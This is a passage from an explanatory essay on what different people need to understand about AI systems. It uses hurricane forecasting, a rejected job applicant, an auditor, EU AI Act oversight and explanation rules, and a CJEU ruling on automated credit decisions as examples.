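Hurricane forecasting meets most of these conditions. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the center ranks the model among its best tools. Michael Lowry wrote in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and had roughly matched them on storm strength.

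Forecasters can check every hurricane forecast within days, because everyone can see where the storm went, whatever the model predicted. Each season also provides a new test on the task they need the model for. No three-rule model predicts hurricanes. The third condition is the doubtful one, because a bad forecast can lead to deaths, but forecasters don't have to rely on one model. If DeepMind's model predicts that a storm will head out to sea and the others predict that it will head towards Miami, forecasters can warn Miami.

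Of the six abilities that Speith and colleagues describe, the forecaster mainly needs the ability to assess, so they can notice when a forecast looks wrong. This requires knowing about storms and the model's past errors. It would also help to predict when the model is likely to fail, for instance with a kind of storm that was rare in its training data. The forecaster doesn't need to explain the network's calculations or be able to design a similar network. A scientist whose ultimate aim is to learn why hurricanes suddenly strengthen needs more than good forecasts.

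### The applicant, the auditor and the developer

In Speith and colleagues' hiring example, a system ranks job applicants, and April is one of those rejected. The company never finds out how well she would have done the job, so the first condition fails. Even if the system were right about 95 per cent of applicants, April couldn't tell from that figure whether she was among the other 5 per cent.

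An applicant ranked by a machine-learning system has different needs depending on what she wants to do. Before applying, she only has to predict roughly how the system will rank her. To try again after a rejection, she has to intervene to change the result, for example by gaining a qualification. If she suspects discrimination, she has to assess what influenced the result. Speith and colleagues connect these needs with the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's view that people must be able to find their way through a system of rules and hold decision-makers to account.

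April can do all this without knowing how the system works inside, but a list of influential features may not be enough. Suppose the list shows that a two-year gap in her employment counted against her. Sex isn't on the list, but if women in her field take such gaps much more often than men, the system may still disadvantage them. April can recognise this only if she knows about that difference. A feature list also can't explain why the company considers employment gaps relevant, so the hiring manager may have to.

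Sam, an external auditor, has to find out whether the system is fair overall. Suppose fairness means inviting men and women to interview at equal rates. If the system invites 30 of 100 men and 18 of 60 women, both rates are 30 per cent, and Sam can calculate this from the outputs alone. He also has to judge whether the system will stay fair, which requires predicting its behaviour. Perhaps few of this year's female applicants had employment gaps. If 20 of next year's 60 do, and the system rejects them all, it will have to invite 18 of the other 40 to keep the rate at 30 per cent.

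Sam could repeat the audit after every round of hiring instead of relying on prediction. This is the kind of substitute Krishnan has in mind, and it works with a complete black box. But the system may treat a whole round of applicants unfairly before he notices.

The developer who has to correct the system must change the system itself, but Sam's figures show only that something is wrong, not what to change. Deleting applicants' sex from the data won't help if the system penalises employment gaps. A developer could retrain the system in different ways until the rates were equal, without understanding why one version worked. But that version might equalise the rates by rejecting well-qualified men at random, so the developer should at least find out which features the change affected. If the company followed Rudin's advice and replaced the system with a readable one, the developer would need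 to be able to design it.

### What the public prefers

Boge cites a question put to a conference audience: if you had cancer, would you choose a human surgeon, with a 15 per cent chance of dying, or a robot surgeon, with a 2 per cent chance? Nobody knows how the robot works, and you can't ask it anything. All but one person chose the human. This doesn't show how much they valued an explanation, because they may have had other reasons to prefer a human surgeon.

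*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of how 2,475 people who were not experts in AI weighed interpretability against accuracy. Participants wanted AI to be interpretable whether it was more or less accurate, and whether it made decisions or only recommended them. They considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high and when the AI was distributing something scarce. But when they had to give up some accuracy to get it, they put accuracy first, even in these situations.

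This fits the argument from medicine better than the audience's answer does. But people in such studies judge systems that aren't making decisions about them. Someone might prefer the more accurate hiring system in a survey and still, without contradicting themselves, want to know why if it rejects them.

### What EU law asks people to understand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much.

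These are mostly abilities to recognise, assess and intervene. A hiring manager could have them without being able to describe the system's internal workings. Speith and colleagues criticised appeals to "sufficient understanding", like the one in the draft of Article 14, because how much is sufficient depends on who needs to understand what, and why.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

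Article 86 is for people in April's position. If a company bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can require the company to explain clearly what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It is in a different chapter from Article 14, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much April could use it before December 2027.

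The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

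The word "actually" matters because Rudin had complained that it was unclear whether European law required explanations to be accurate or faithful to the model. After this ruling, the bank could hardly satisfy the law with the surrogate that attributes a refusal to the applicant's age.

The sentence "An income of 45,000 would have been enough" is close to what the court had in mind. But Xuan, Small and colleagues found that people often misjudge what such a counterfactual means, so a letter can comply with the law and still leave many applicants misunderstanding the decision. The ruling and Article 86 cover the information people receive but don't require companies to test whether they understood it.

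### Writing the need down

In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose that before engineers build a system, they specify what people need to understand, as they already specify how fast or secure the system must be. Each requirement has a stated purpose, and the researchers distinguish four: deciding what to pursue, acting effectively, governing collective choices (which includes holding people accountable), and understanding something for its own sake. Engineers also state who needs to understand what, how deeply, with what help, what would count as evidence of success, what resources this may take, and who can revise the requirement and when.

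For the forecaster and April, the requirements might look like this:

| | Forecaster | April |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Acting effectively | Holding the company accountable |
| What to understand | When the model's forecasts are likely to be wrong | What led to her rejection |
| Depth | Typical errors in path and strength, but no internal workings | One decision, including any influence of her sex |
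| Help allowed | Other models and records of past storms | The company's letter and an adviser |
| Evidence | The forecaster picks out the bad forecasts in a set of past storms | Volunteers who read similar letters can say what influenced the decision |
| Cost | One day of training each season | One test of the letters each year |
| Revision | The head of forecasting, after each update of the model | The company's legal department, after a complaint or a new ruling |

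The evidence differs because it is reasonable to ask the forecaster to take a test, but not to require April to pass one before she gets her explanation. The company therefore has to test its letters on other people.

Such a table makes it harder for a company to claim that it has met a need for understanding just by providing an explanation. But Zhu and colleagues haven't shown that their approach works in practice. They tried it only on two imaginary cases and judged the results themselves.

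One of these cases concerns an energy-storage material that gradually degrades. Automated tests have established that it performs well within certain limits, and further human checks would not improve that finding. The operators need to know those limits and recognise when to call a specialist. The scientists want to know which of two explanations of the degradation is right, even if the answer would not change how the operators use the material. The material meets every condition for use as a black box, but the scientists still have a reason to understand it.

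Mathematicians are in a similar position. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts with supporting proof files. The Association for Human Mathematics responded by calling for a return to a vision of science "that centers human understanding". When a computer has checked every step of a proof, a mathematician has an excellent reason to believe the theorem but may also want to know why it is true.
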